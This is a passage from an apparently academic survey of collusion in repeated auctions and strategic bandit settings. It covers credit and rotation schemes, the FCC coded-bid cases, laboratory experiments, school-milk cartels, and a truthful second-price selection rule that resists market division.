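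If the seller publishes the winning bid, bidders can use their bids to reveal their values instead of talking. In a variant of Aoyagi's scheme, each bidder adds a tiny amount to the minimum bid, and this amount rises with the bidder's value. With uniform values and no reserve price, a bidder with value $v$ might bid $0.005v$. The bidder with the higher value wins and pays almost nothing, and everyone can work out the winner's value from the published bid. A winning bid of 0.004 means a value of 0.8, and the bidders set the winner's chance of a penalty accordingly. To decide whether the penalty applies, they also need a random draw that both can see, such as a published lottery number. Patient bidders can get as close as they like to the 89 per cent they would earn by talking. Publishing winning bids can therefore give a ring all the information it needs, even though the disclosure looks harmless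 because every published price is close to the minimum.

### Keeping a running balance

Aoyagi's 2003 scheme wastes items because it collects each debt soon after the win that caused it. If one bidder wins this week and the other wins next week, their debts largely cancel, and neither needs to stand aside. A ring that keeps a running balance can let many debts cancel this way and collect only when one member owes a lot.

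*Efficient Collusion in Repeated Auctions with Communication* (Aoyagi, 2007) proves that patient bidders who talk before each sale can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible profit in many settings. The proof requires values with finitely many levels. For two bidders it needs further conditions, but it covers independent private values spread evenly over any finite number of steps between 0 and 1.

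Collusion requires weaker conditions with three or more bidders than with two. With two, any future profit that the ring takes from one bidder has to go to the other, which affects what the other wants to report. With three, the ring can penalise one bidder for its report and shift the lost profit to a third bidder instead. A larger ring can also follow a simple rule in which recent winners stand aside and the item goes to the recent loser with the highest value.

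Vergote notes that there is no comparable theorem for values that can fall anywhere in a range. Real bidders count in whole cents, so this restriction matters less in a real market than in the proof. The more practical gap is that the theorem guarantees success only if bidders are patient enough, and it doesn't specify how patient they must be.

In *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (2001), Athey and Bagwell found a case in which firms can reach the maximum joint profit without being infinitely patient. As Aoyagi describes their model, two firms talk to each other, each firm's private information can take only two levels, and the two are equally well placed to serve the customer at least half of the time. When they are equally placed, their joint profit is the same whichever firm gets the sale, so a firm that owes its rival a favour can repay it then by giving up the sale. Similarly,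 the more often bidders' values coincide, the less a ring loses when its members repay favours.

### A credit scheme, round by round

In *Efficient Cooperation in Simple Strategies*, Olszewski and Safronov turn the running balance into a rule that people could follow with a few poker chips. They trace the idea to Möbius's 2001 model of two people trading favours. In their model, two bidders each have either a high or a low value in every round, and they pass a fixed number of imaginary credits between them, each starting with half.

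1. Before the sale, both bidders announce "high" or "low".
2. If the announcements differ, the bidder that said "high" should win. If they match, the bidders pick the winner by a fair lottery.
3. The chosen winner bids a tiny amount and the other bids zero.
4. The winner gives the loser one credit.
5. A bidder with no credits lets the other win the next sale, whatever their values, and receives one credit for it.
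6. If the wrong bidder ever wins, both compete from then on.

With four credits in total, play might go like this:

| Round | A's value | B's value | Winner | A's credits afterwards | B's credits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Low | A | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Low | High | B | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | High | High | A, by lottery | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | High | Low | A | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | High | Low | B | 1 | 3 |

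Only round 5 goes to the bidder who values the item less, because A has run out of credits and must let B win.

Bidders will announce their values honestly only if a credit is worth the right amount. Saying "high" instead of "low" raises a bidder's chance of winning by one half, from zero to one half if the other bidder says "high" and from one half to one if the other says "low". The winner gives up a credit and the loser receives one, so winning leaves a bidder with two fewer credits than losing would. On average, then, a bidder that says "high" instead of "low" gains half the value of the item and ends up with one fewer credit. It will tell the truth if a credit is worth more than half the low value and less than half the high value.

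Suppose the high value is 1, the low value is 0.4, and each is equally likely. For honesty to pay, a credit must be worth between 0.2 and 0.5. In a normal round, each bidder earns 0.425 on average. A bidder who runs out of credits misses a round and loses that 0.425. A bidder who holds all the credits is guaranteed a win worth 0.7 on average, which is 0.275 more than usual. For a very patient bidder, a credit is therefore worth between 0.275 and 0.425, and more when the bidder has few left. This is within the required range, so honesty pays at every balance.

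With $m$ credits in total, one of the bidders has none in a fraction $1/m$ of rounds over the long run. The winner of those rounds doesn't depend on values, so the bidders earn only as much as they would from rotation. In the example, rotation gives them a combined 0.70 per round, and the highest possible profit is 0.85. Four credits bring them to about 0.81 and twenty to about 0.84. They cannot increase the number indefinitely, because a credit has value only through what happens when someone runs out. With more credits, that happens later, so the bidders must be more patient.

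The announcements before each sale identify the higher value and also expose cheating, because once the bidders have agreed on a winner, any other winner must have cheated. Without announcements, the bidders could bid one cent for "low" and two cents for "high", and leave ties to the auctioneer. But in the example, a bidder with a high value would then bid three cents to win the ties as well, since a win is worth 1 to that bidder and the two credits at stake are worth at most 0.85. If only the winner's name is public, its rival cannot distinguish this from a lucky tie-break.

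Firms can also coordinate this way without talking if they can see each other's prices. Olszewski and Safronov apply their scheme to two firms that set prices for a single customer each period. A firm with low costs charges slightly less than the customer's maximum, and a firm with high costs charges the maximum. Both prices are public, so each firm can see whether the other claims low or high costs, keep count of the credits and notice any price other than these two.

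### What the bidders have to see and say

The table compares the schemes for two patient bidders. The percentages assume uniform values and no reserve price.

| Scheme | What bidders must see | What they must say | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Who won | Nothing, once they have an order | 75% |
| Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz | Who won | Nothing | More than 75%, less than 100% |
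| Vergote | The bids | Their values, before each sale | 83% |
| Aoyagi, 2003, with a centre | Who won | Their values, before each sale | 89% |
| Aoyagi, 2003, with coded bids | Who won, the winning bid and a random draw | Nothing | Just under 89% |
| Aoyagi, 2007 | Who won | Their values, before each sale | Close to 100%, for a finite number of levels |
| Olszewski and Safronov | Who won | "High" or "low", before each sale | Close to 100%, for two levels |

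Rotation takes bidders halfway from competition to the highest possible profit, and it requires very little of them. Bidders use the more elaborate schemes to try to gain the other half. A seller that prevents bidders from talking and hides their bids may deny them part of that half, but they can still rotate. The extra profit also depends on how much the bidders' values differ in each sale. Aoyagi shows that when all bidders value each item almost equally, even a scheme that sometimes ignores their reports comes close to the maximum, since it hardly matters who wins.

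### Unequal bidders, finer values and an active seller

The simple credit scheme works only for two bidders in symmetric positions. Olszewski and Safronov give an example in which two players share an item each round, and one of them values it more in a fraction $\theta$ of rounds. If $\theta$ is above one half, that player spends credits faster than it earns them. It has none left in at least about $(2\theta - 1)/(2\theta)$ of rounds, or a sixth of them when $\theta = 0.6$, however many credits there are.

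The players can correct the drift by having the keener one hand over a credit for only some of its wins, in this case two thirds, chosen by a random draw that both can see. Arms with unequal means similarly weight their pick counts to hold unequal shares. In both cases the parties have to agree on the weights, which makes the scheme harder to run without talking.

Even with random transfers, credits can fall short of the maximum when values have more levels. Olszewski and Safronov prove that this happens, however patient the players are, when two players each value an item at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. With three or more players, it is also unclear who should receive a credit when several of them stand aside for one winner. Aoyagi showed in 2007 that larger rings can overcome these difficulties, but they need more complicated bookkeeping than two players exchanging credits.

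The schemes also assume that the seller never reacts, which Aoyagi calls the most severe restriction of the 2003 model. Even a fixed reserve price gives bidders much less reason to collude. With two bidders, uniform values and no reserve, perfect collusion doubles the bidders' profit compared with competition. With a reserve of 0.5, it raises their profit by only about 25 per cent. Larionov (2023) lets the seller adjust the reserve price as the sales go on. In that model, each buyer's value has two possible levels, and the seller must publish every bid and cannot commit to future reserve prices. Even so, in one equilibrium the buyers collude and a very patient seller takes almost the entire surplus. Other equilibria may leave the buyers with more.

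## How parties who cannot talk settle on one division

Rotation works only if every bidder follows the same order, and arms can hold their shares only if they all aim for the same division. The existence of an equilibrium doesn't explain how the parties all came to play it. Because they can't talk to agree on a scheme, each has to arrive at the same one separately.

### Many stable divisions

In a long game, two arms worth 1 and 0.8 would both accept any division that gives arm 1 more than 20 per cent of the rounds and leaves some for arm 2.

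| Arm 1's share of the rounds | Arm 1 keeps per round | Arm 2 keeps per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 50% (equal split) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 56% (proportional to means) | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Both arms prefer every row to competition, but arm 1 would choose the last row and arm 2 the first. Economists call this problem equilibrium selection. If each arm follows its favourite row, one of them will eventually start the punishment, just as when arms disagree about the ratio of their means.

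Identical arms can settle on a division more easily because an equal split is the only one that treats them all alike. They can enforce it with a single rule that gives no arm a special role. Several values would work for the small payment and for the tolerance of a rival's lead, so the arms still have to settle on the same ones.

Theorists often assume that the players have already settled on one equilibrium. Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Tacit Collusion*, note that a repeated auction has infinitely many equilibria, and they model collusion by picking the one with the highest total profit for the bidders. That choice can greatly affect what the seller earns. In the auction they design, the seller holds a sale only if every bidder first pays a contribution, and the bidders' other payments go to one another. If the bidders are very patient, the seller can set the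 contribution at almost their entire expected profit. In the equilibrium that is most profitable for the bidders, they all pay it, and the seller captures nearly all the gains from trade. But a bidder who expects someone else to refuse has no reason to contribute, so there is also an equilibrium in which everyone refuses and the seller earns nothing.

### Bidders without names

In bid rotation, someone has to go first. If two dealers both plan to buy in odd weeks, they bid against each other in those weeks and both stay away in the others. Nothing about the auction indicates which dealer should start.

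In *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions*, Andreas Blume and Paul Heidhues build this difficulty into their model. Their definition of tacit collusion excludes any agreement made before the first sale. Bidders see only who won each sale, and their strategies cannot single out a rival until that rival has won.

If bidders never use names, they cannot collude. Suppose two dealers both plan to bid the minimum and let chance pick the winner. A dealer who badly wants this week's lot can add a cent and be sure of winning. The other dealer sees only that it lost, which would have happened half the time anyway. Since both must bid by the same rule in every later sale, this week's winner is no worse off next week than the loser, so each dealer bids as if every sale were the only one.

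When strategies can depend on who has won, both dealers can follow the same rule and let the first sale assign their roles. For example, they might compete in the first week and then take turns buying, starting with the loser of that sale.

Larger groups take longer to settle on a division. Among ten bidders, nine different ones have to win before everyone has a name, since the tenth is then identified by elimination. Until then, the bidders without names still have a reason to outbid one another. The first nine sales make up 31 per cent of the present value of the whole series at a discount factor of 0.96, which is about the minimum for rotation among ten bidders, but less than 1 per cent at a discount factor of 0.999.

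Blume and Heidhues find the same contrast between impatient and patient bidders. Being unable to communicate limits what impatient bidders can do and earn, but sufficiently patient bidders can earn about as much as if they could agree on their strategies. In a 2001 version of the paper, they add that patient bidders can do better than rotation, but that collusion need not be efficient, whether or not the bidders communicate.

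This solves only part of the selection problem. The strategy must treat nameless bidders alike, but the model still assumes that they have all arrived at the same one. "The first winner buys in even weeks" and "the first winner buys in odd weeks" both meet the requirement, and two dealers following different versions would still clash.

Real suppliers, however, usually know which of them is the largest, whose plant is closest to the customer and who held the contract last year, and they can use these facts to assign roles before the first sale. Strategic arms know one another's mean rewards from the start, so they can tell which arm is stronger before the principal picks either.

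### Messages in the digits of a bid

Bidders who are not allowed to talk can still send messages through their bids if their rivals can see them. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, auctioned 1,479 mobile-phone licences between August 1996 and January 1997. It offered them all at once, three for each of 493 numbered areas. Bidding lasted 276 rounds, and after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name.

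A bid alone can be hard to interpret. As the Department of Justice explained in *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998), a firm might bid because it wanted the licence, had to stay active to keep its right to bid later, or wanted to raise a rival's costs. It might also be warning the rival to stop bidding for a different licence. Some firms made the warning clear by ending their bids with an area's number.

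Chief Judge Ginsburg (2002) described one such exchange in a federal appeals court ruling, *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Mercury PCS and High Plains Wireless both wanted a licence in Lubbock, Texas (area 264), and both were also bidding for licences in Amarillo (area 013).

1. Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock, with Amarillo's number in the last three digits.
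2. High Plains bid for Lubbock again.
3. Mercury bid $1,615,264 for Amarillo, with Lubbock's number at the end.
4. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock.

Mercury had in effect proposed that it take Lubbock and High Plains take Amarillo, and had shown what would happen if High Plains refused. The two firms ended up with that division. The digits added only $13 and $264 to bids of more than a million dollars. The threat was riskier, since Mercury might have had to buy the Amarillo licence at the price it had bid.

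High Plains complained to the FCC while the auction was still running. In a 1997 notice, *MERCURY PCS II, LLC*, the FCC found Mercury apparently liable for a $650,000 penalty. The trade publication RCR Wireless reported in *MERCURY TO FIGHT $650,000 FINE FROM FCC IN BID-SIGNALING CASE* that the penalty was $50,000 per improper signal, which works out to 13 signals.

The FCC withdrew the fine in 1998 because it decided that its rule against collusion had not given Mercury fair notice that coded bids were forbidden. In the 2002 ruling, Ginsburg wrote that the rule "probably did prohibit Mercury's conduct", but the court accepted the FCC's reasoning and let Mercury keep the Lubbock licence. The FCC had expected that several rounds of open bidding might help firms enforce agreements they had made elsewhere, but not that firms would collude through the bids themselves.

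In November 1998, the Department of Justice filed civil complaints alleging that Mercury and two other bidders, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding, had used coded bids to reach illegal agreements not to bid against one another. The proposed settlements barred all three from using such codes in future FCC auctions, and Omnipoint settled without admitting anything. Bidders who signal this way therefore cannot assume that the law will tolerate it as tacit collusion, because the authorities may treat an exchange of bids as an agreement.

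Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung also infer from the coded bids in the first FCC auction that the FCC had apparently managed to keep bidders from talking beforehand, since bidders who had been able to talk would not have needed a code. But they could still communicate through the bids themselves.

Firms in Germany's 1999 auction of mobile-phone frequencies also divided the market by signalling through their bids, according to a study by Jehiel and Moldovanu cited in Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*. Strategic arms could use the same method under explicit observation, but not under tacit observation, where the other arms would never see the digits.

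### Pairs that learned to collude in silence

Field data rarely show whether bidders have colluded without talking, because an outsider who sees low bids does not know what the items were worth to the bidders. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk avoided this problem by running auctions in the laboratory, where they set the values themselves.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, bid in groups of two or five for two items, A and B, which were sold at the same time in open ascending auctions. Each bidder's value for each item was a random whole number from 1 to 100, redrawn for every auction. A group stayed together for up to 25 auctions without knowing which would be the last, and its members could communicate only by bidding. In some groups, a bidder who won both items received a bonus of 50 or 101.

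Kwasnica and Sherstyuk classed a group as collusive if its average price was less than half the competitive price, calculated as if there were no bonus.

| Bidders | Bonus for winning both items | Collusive groups, first-time participants | Collusive groups, experienced participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 3 of 30 | 10 of 18 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 6 |
| 2 | 101 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 11 |
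| 5 | None, 50 or 101 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 6 |

Experience mattered most when there was no bonus, but it had to be experience of bidding in pairs. Among pairs whose members had all bid in pairs before, 7 of 12 colluded. With a bonus of 50, five pairs whose members had earlier experience in groups of any size all competed. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk suggest that people who have seen only competition in a group of five may keep competing in a smaller one.

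The pairs that colluded without a bonus often used a strategy that Brusco and Lopomo had described in theory. Each bidder opens on the item it values more. If they choose different items, both stop bidding and pay the minimum. If they choose the same item, they raise its price until one of them would rather have the other item cheaply.

Suppose one bidder values A at 38 and B at 8, while the other values A at 36 and B at 29. Both start on A. When its price reaches 8, the second bidder can make a profit of at most 27 by raising the bid to 9, or 28 by taking B for 1, so it switches to B. The bidding has then settled who takes which item, at a small cost to the bidders. The first gets A for 8 and the second gets B for 1, so the seller receives 9. If they had competed, the same bidders would have won the same items for 36 and 8, a total of 44.

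A bonus for winning both items makes splitting them less attractive, because neither bidder earns the bonus. The pair does better by rotating, with one bidder taking both items in one auction and the other taking both in the next. The table shows how much of the highest possible joint surplus a pair would have kept under each strategy, given the values that first-time participants drew.

| Bonus | Competition | Splitting the items | Rotation | What collusive pairs did |
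|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 81% | 74% | Split the items in over 80% of auctions |
| 50 | 26% | 54% | 87% | One bidder usually took both |
| 101 | 19% | 47% | 91% | One bidder took both in 92% of auctions |

Brusco and Lopomo's strategy does not cover a bonus of 50, so the figure for splitting in that case assumes that chance decides who gets which item.

The pairs that colluded therefore tended to choose the more profitable kind of division, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung's selection rule assumes. But the rule does not predict which pairs would collude. About one in five of all 97 pairs did. The gain from rotation was largest with a bonus of 101, yet only 2 of 27 pairs rotated. In groups of five with no bonus, rotation would have raised the bidders' share of the surplus from about 19 to 59 per cent, but no group rotated.

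Some bidders seem to have punished rivals who would not cooperate. Of the 151 bidders in groups without a bonus, 45 bid more than an item was worth to them in at least two auctions. Including groups with a bonus, 79 bidders did this, and only one of them belonged to a collusive group. When there was no bonus, 83 per cent of these excessive bids came after a rival had bid more than 5 on both items, which Kwasnica and Sherstyuk count as breaking a collusive arrangement. This is weak evidence of punishment, because ordinary competitors also bid more than 5 on both items. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk call the overbidding only suggestive.

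### What talk and money add

Agranov and Yariv (2017), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, studied a setting where silent collusion should be much harder. Two people made sealed bids for an item that each of them privately valued at between 0 and 100. The computer formed new pairs at random for each auction, so a bidder could not count on a favour in return. Some pairs could exchange messages before bidding. Others could also send each other money after seeing the result, though they didn't have to.

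In half the sessions the winner paid its own bid (a first-price auction), and in the other half it paid the loser's bid (a second-price auction). Agranov and Yariv counted an outcome as collusive if the price was 2 or less.

| | First-price: collusive outcomes | First-price: average revenue | Second-price: collusive outcomes | Second-price: average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | Under 2% | 50.2 | Under 2% | 48.3 |
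| Messages | Under 14% | 36.5 | Under 23% | 28.3 |
| Messages and money | 71% | 8.7 | 79% | 8.0 |

Messages alone had a limited effect because they gave the loser no reason to bid low. Only the winner profits from a low price, and the two may never meet again. When bidders could also send money, most pairs told each other their values and let the one with the higher value win for almost nothing. When the price was close to zero, winners passed on 44 per cent of their surplus on average, and most often exactly half, although a selfish winner would have kept it all. Equal division thus helped these bidders choose an outcome, as it can for identical arms.

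Agranov and Yariv also ran repeated versions of these auctions, with and without messages before each round. Repetition did not produce more collusion than a single auction with messages and money, and prices in first-price auctions were significantly higher even when bidders could talk. The repeated auctions were less efficient because pairs that could talk tended to take turns winning instead of letting the bidder with the higher value win.

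The two experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk found that some silent pairs kept prices below the competitive prediction, while Agranov and Yariv found that repetition worked less well than talk and money. Their measures also differ, since the first study counts groups by their average price and the second counts single auctions with a price near zero.

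The auctions also gave bidders different opportunities. With two items on sale, both bidders could win something at once, and in an open auction each could see within seconds whether the other had accepted the split. In a sealed auction for one item, the loser got nothing that round and had to trust its rival to let it win the next one.

The strategic-arms game is more like the repeated sealed auction, since only one arm wins each round and the others may not see what it pays. The laboratory results therefore suggest that arms will find it harder to divide the market without communicating than the most successful pairs did, particularly if there are several arms. But the students had at most 25 auctions in a session to learn from one another, and arms may have thousands of rounds.

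### Two rings that sold milk to schools

A ring whose members can talk must still choose how to divide the market, and its choice depends partly on whether they can pay one another. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) compared two groups of dairies that rigged bids for school-milk contracts in the 1980s, one in Florida and one around Dallas and Fort Worth, Texas. Ten firms in Florida and seven in Texas pleaded guilty.

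School boards took sealed bids every year and announced all of them on the day they awarded a contract. The award dates were spread between April and July, so if a member of a ring broke the arrangement, the ring could punish it in the same season. There were about 239 contracts a year in Florida and 136 in the Texas data.

An indictment in Florida described payments to firms for submitting bids they meant to lose. Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of such payments in Texas, where the ring seems to have kept its members content by giving each a steady share of the contracts.

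| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Side payments | Yes, according to an indictment | No legal evidence |
| Contracts that stayed with the previous year's winner | 41% | 79% |
| Yearly variation in ring members' shares of contracts (standard deviation on a log-odds scale) | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The share of Florida contracts that stayed with the same dairy from one year to the next would have been lower without the dairies outside the ring. Those dairies kept 70 per cent of their contracts each year, while the ring's members kept 35 per cent. One member won 33 per cent of all Florida contracts in 1982, 1 per cent in 1983 and 19 per cent in 1984. In Texas, the share of the ring's largest winner rose from 15 to 27 per cent over the decade, but never changed by more than about 3 percentage points in a year.

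Side payments explain the difference. A ring that can pay the losers can give each contract to whichever member can supply it most cheaply, even if one firm wins a third of the market one year and almost nothing the next. Without payments, a member that won almost nothing would have little reason to stay in the ring. Pesendorfer checked several other explanations, including a lack of rival dairies in parts of Texas and costs that rose or fell together across Florida, and found that they did not explain the difference.

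Firms can keep steady market shares while contracts go to the firms better suited to supply them. The Texas dairies lost about 21 per cent of their existing districts each year, and another member won about 72 per cent of those. A firm that lost one district usually gained another in the same year, so the members could exchange contracts while their totals stayed almost the same.

Pesendorfer describes a rule that would let a ring do this well without money. Each member ranks all the contracts from most to least wanted, and each contract goes to the member that ranked it highest, with a coin toss to break ties. Suppose dairy A ranks four contracts in the order W, X, Y, Z, and dairy B ranks them W, Y, X, Z. A gets X, B gets Y, and they toss coins for W and Z. Neither can gain by claiming to want everything, because moving one contract up the list moves another down. Credits discourage the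 same kind of overclaiming among bidders who trade favours over time. Pesendorfer proves that with enough contracts, and costs that are independent from one contract to the next, the ring comes close to the profit it could make with side payments.

Both groups were illegal cartels, so their success does not show that dairies would have found the same divisions without communicating. Suppliers must communicate to exchange ranked lists, but they could follow the simplest part of the Texas pattern, in which most firms keep the districts they already have, without doing so. The previous year's awards show who supplied each district and how large each supplier's share was, and every supplier can see at once when a rival bids low in a district that isn't its own.

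## Choosing a selection rule that resists division

Arms can divide a low-regret principal's rounds among themselves because the principal keeps adjusting its picks to their payments. A principal can prevent this by settling on one arm and one price early in the game, then ignoring the other arms' offers.

In a second-price auction for a single sale, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder gains by bidding anything but its true value. Mao (2018) explains in *Algorithms in Strategic or Noisy Environments* that the principal can't simply hold such an auction at the start, because a contractor may not know what it costs to work on a client's home until it has worked there several times. The auction therefore also needs a learning period, and Braverman and colleagues, including Mao, designed a rule that combines the two.

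### The second-price rule

In the simplest version, each arm knows its own mean and can pay more than it earned in a bad round.

1. The principal picks each arm once. Whatever arm $i$ pays in that round, $w_i$, counts as its report of its mean.
2. The arm with the highest report wins. The principal tells it the second-highest report, $w'$, which becomes its price.
3. The principal picks the winner for the next $R$ rounds, which is nearly the whole game. If the winner ever pays anything other than $w'$, the principal drops it at once. If it pays $w'$ every time, it gets a bonus round in which it can keep everything.
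4. Each losing arm gets one free round, in which it too can keep everything.
5. Every arm gets a further $u + \ln w_i$ free rounds, or none if this number is negative. An arm entitled to 1.7 rounds gets one for certain and a second with probability 0.7.

Here $u = 1 - \ln \mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest mean above zero, and $R = T - (u+2)K - 1$.

After step 2, a losing arm has no influence on the winner's picks. Even if it would pay its full value, the principal never finds out because it doesn't pick that arm. The rule has high regret against hostile payments for the same reason. If a losing arm began offering far more in round 100, the principal would miss all of the increase.

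### Why an arm reports its true mean

A report is a real payment, so a high one is expensive, but it also earns more free rounds. From steps 1 and 5 together, an arm with mean $\mu$ that reports $w$ expects to keep

$$(\mu - w) + \mu\,(u + \ln w)$$

The derivative is $-1 + \mu/w$, which is positive when $w$ is below $\mu$ and negative when $w$ is above it, so the arm does best by reporting exactly $\mu$. In forecasting, this kind of reward is called a logarithmic scoring rule.

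For an arm with a mean of 0.6, and $u = 2.2$, the sums look like this:

| Report | Kept in step 1 | Free rounds in step 5 | Total expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 1.98 | 0.99 |

The report also decides who wins. A winner can pay its price throughout, or it can keep everything in the first of the $R$ rounds and accept being dropped. Its expected payoff from step 3 is the better of the two:

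$$\max\{R(\mu - w') + \mu,\; \mu\}$$

The 2017 preprint has "min" in this formula, but the argument needs "max", because the winner chooses. A losing arm gets $\mu$ from its free round in step 4, so winning is better only when the price is below $\mu$, and an arm that reports $\mu$ wins in exactly those cases. Without step 4, a weak arm could report more than $\mu$, win, keep the reward from one round and leave.

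The bonus round gives the winner a reason to make the last payment. By then the winner has no future picks to protect, but it gives up $w'$ to get a round worth $\mu$ on average, and $\mu$ is at least $w'$.

Telling the truth is thus a dominant strategy, meaning that it is an arm's best choice whatever the other arms do.

### Three arms over 10,000 rounds

Suppose three arms have means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Then $u = 1 - \ln 0.3$, or about 2.2, and $R$ is about 9,986. The arms report their means, and the first arm wins and pays 0.6 in each of the 9,986 rounds. Including the 1.8 from the initial reports, the principal receives about 5,990, almost exactly the second-highest mean times the number of rounds.

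Under the second-price rule, the first arm keeps just under 3,000, the second 1.6 and the third 0.6. With a low-regret principal, the same arms could split the rounds equally and keep nearly 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000. The strongest arm does about as well under either rule, so the revenue from the second-price rule comes mainly from what the other two arms would have kept by sharing the market.

The principal has to choose $u$ without knowing the means. Allowing for means as low as 0.01 raises $u$ to 5.6, and the rule then uses only about ten more rounds. Guessing $\mu_{\min}$ too high does more harm, because any arm whose mean is below the guess would rather report zero, and the second-best arm might be one of them.

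The rule also relies on the principal to grant the free rounds it promised. Once it has the reports, the principal would earn more by skipping them. The model rules this out by assuming that the principal commits to its algorithm beforehand.

### Why no rule can promise more

In the example, the strongest arm still keeps 0.3 a round. No truthful rule can guarantee the principal a fixed share of that advantage, according to a lemma in Mao's thesis. For any fixed $\alpha$ above zero, there are means for which the principal receives less than $\mu_2 + \alpha(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$ per round.

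The obstacle is that a strong arm can pass itself off as a slightly weaker one. Suppose each arm earns a fixed amount every time it is picked, and the best arm earns $x$ more than the runner-up. Let $q(x)$ be the share of rounds that the rule gives to an arm with that advantage. An arm with a slightly larger advantage can copy that arm's behaviour, get the same picks, make the same payments and keep the extra earnings. These extra earnings add up as the advantage grows from zero to $x$, so the best arm must keep at least $\int_0^x q(y)\,dy$ per round.

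The picks produce at most $\mu_2 + x\,q(x)$ per round altogether, so the principal can only receive $\mu_2 + \alpha x$ if

$$x\,q(x) - \int_0^x q(y)\,dy \;\geq\; \alpha x$$

Let $A(x)$ be the average of $q$ between zero and $x$. The condition then becomes $A'(x) \geq \alpha/x$, so $A$ must rise by at least $\alpha$ whenever the advantage grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Since $A$ is an average of shares, it cannot exceed 1, so no rule can satisfy the condition throughout if the possible advantages span a factor of more than $e^{1/\alpha}$.

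For a principal that wants half the advantage, this factor is only 7.4, so the promise fails if the advantage could be anything from 0.05 to 0.4, an eightfold range. For a principal that wants a tenth, the factor is about 22,000. The limit therefore depends on how little the principal knows about the advantage. A buyer that knows its best supplier can afford 0.8 a round may refuse to accept less.

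### From exact to approximate equilibria

In their 2019 abstract, Braverman and colleagues state that their selection rule guarantees the second-highest mean, minus $o(T)$, in every $o(T)$-approximate equilibrium. Their 2017 preprint did not include this guarantee. They changed the rule between the two versions, and Mao's thesis shows why the change was necessary.

In Mao's example, two arms have the same mean $\mu$. Both report it, so the price is $\mu$ and the winner gains nothing by paying. It therefore stops paying in its first round as winner. It loses only the bonus round, which is worth at most 1, so the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium for any slack larger than 1. The principal receives two payments in the whole game.

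Arms with unequal means can also eliminate nearly all of the principal's revenue. In the game with means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, if the second and third arms report zero, the first arm wins at a price of zero for 9,986 rounds, and the principal's revenue falls from 5,990 to 0.9. The second arm loses about 0.42 by not reporting its true mean, and the third loses nothing. No arm could gain more than 0.42 by changing its strategy, so this too is an approximate equilibrium, much tighter than the collusive equilibria against low-regret rules.

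The revised rule raises the stakes by replacing single rounds with blocks of $B$ rounds. The principal picks each arm $B$ times and takes its average payment as its report. The bonus for a loyal winner, the losers' free rounds and the rewards for honest reports all grow by the same factor. For a slack of $\varepsilon$, Mao sets

$$B = \frac{2\,\varepsilon^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}}{\mu_{\min}}$$

A winner that walks away now gives up at least $2\varepsilon^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, which is more than $\varepsilon$. An arm that understates its mean by a small amount $d$ loses about $Bd^2/(2\mu)$. In an approximate equilibrium that loss can't be more than $\varepsilon$, so $d$ is at most of order $(\varepsilon/T)^{3/8}$. The learning rounds and rewards take up a fraction of the game of order $(\varepsilon/T)^{1/4}$. This fraction and $d$ both go to zero if $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $T$.

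They shrink slowly, though. With the three arms above, learning and rewards take up about $125(\varepsilon/T)^{1/4}$ of the rounds, so the game must last more than about 240 million rounds per unit of slack for the principal to charge the winner anything. With a slack of 1 and a billion rounds, the principal would spend about 70 per cent of the game on learning and rewards and collect about 42 per cent of the amount implied by the second-highest mean.

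The principal must also choose $\varepsilon$ in advance. The equal-split strategies for two arms have a guaranteed slack of almost 100 million after a billion rounds, far more than the revised rule could cover in a game of that length. The theorems showing that low-regret rules fail and that the revised rule succeeds both apply to extremely long games. In a market with a few thousand rounds, only the simple rule is usable, and it works only if suppliers care about very small gains.

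### When some arms are honest

An honest arm always passes on everything it earns. Because its earnings vary, it can't pay exactly $w'$ every time, as the simple rule requires. The revised rule therefore uses the winner's average payment and allows it to fall short by up to $M = 8B^{-1/2}\ln(KT)$. A strategic arm takes advantage of this by paying $M$ less than its price, but the rewards in the revised rule lead every strategic arm to report $M$ more than its mean at the start. When the price comes from another strategic arm's report, the underpayment and the overstatement cancel.

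The principal does not need to know which arms are honest. Mao's theorem guarantees that, apart from a small loss, it receives per round the larger of the second-highest mean among the strategic arms and the highest mean among the honest ones. If the strategic arms are worth 0.9 and 0.6, an honest arm worth 0.7 raises the principal's income from 0.6 to 0.7. An honest arm worth 0.95 would win and pass on the full 0.95. When every arm is honest, the principal gets the best mean, as it would from an ordinary bandit algorithm.

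Arms that don't know their own means can follow a similar strategy. During the learning phase, each pays what it earned plus $M$, which gives the right average. This strategy is no longer exactly dominant, but an arm could gain no more than $o(T)$ by switching to another.

### What the runner-up can do for the winner

Truthfulness ensures only that no arm gains by deviating from the truth alone. *Leveraging Collusion In Combinatorial Auctions* notes more generally that two or more players may gain by deviating together, even when each has a dominant strategy.

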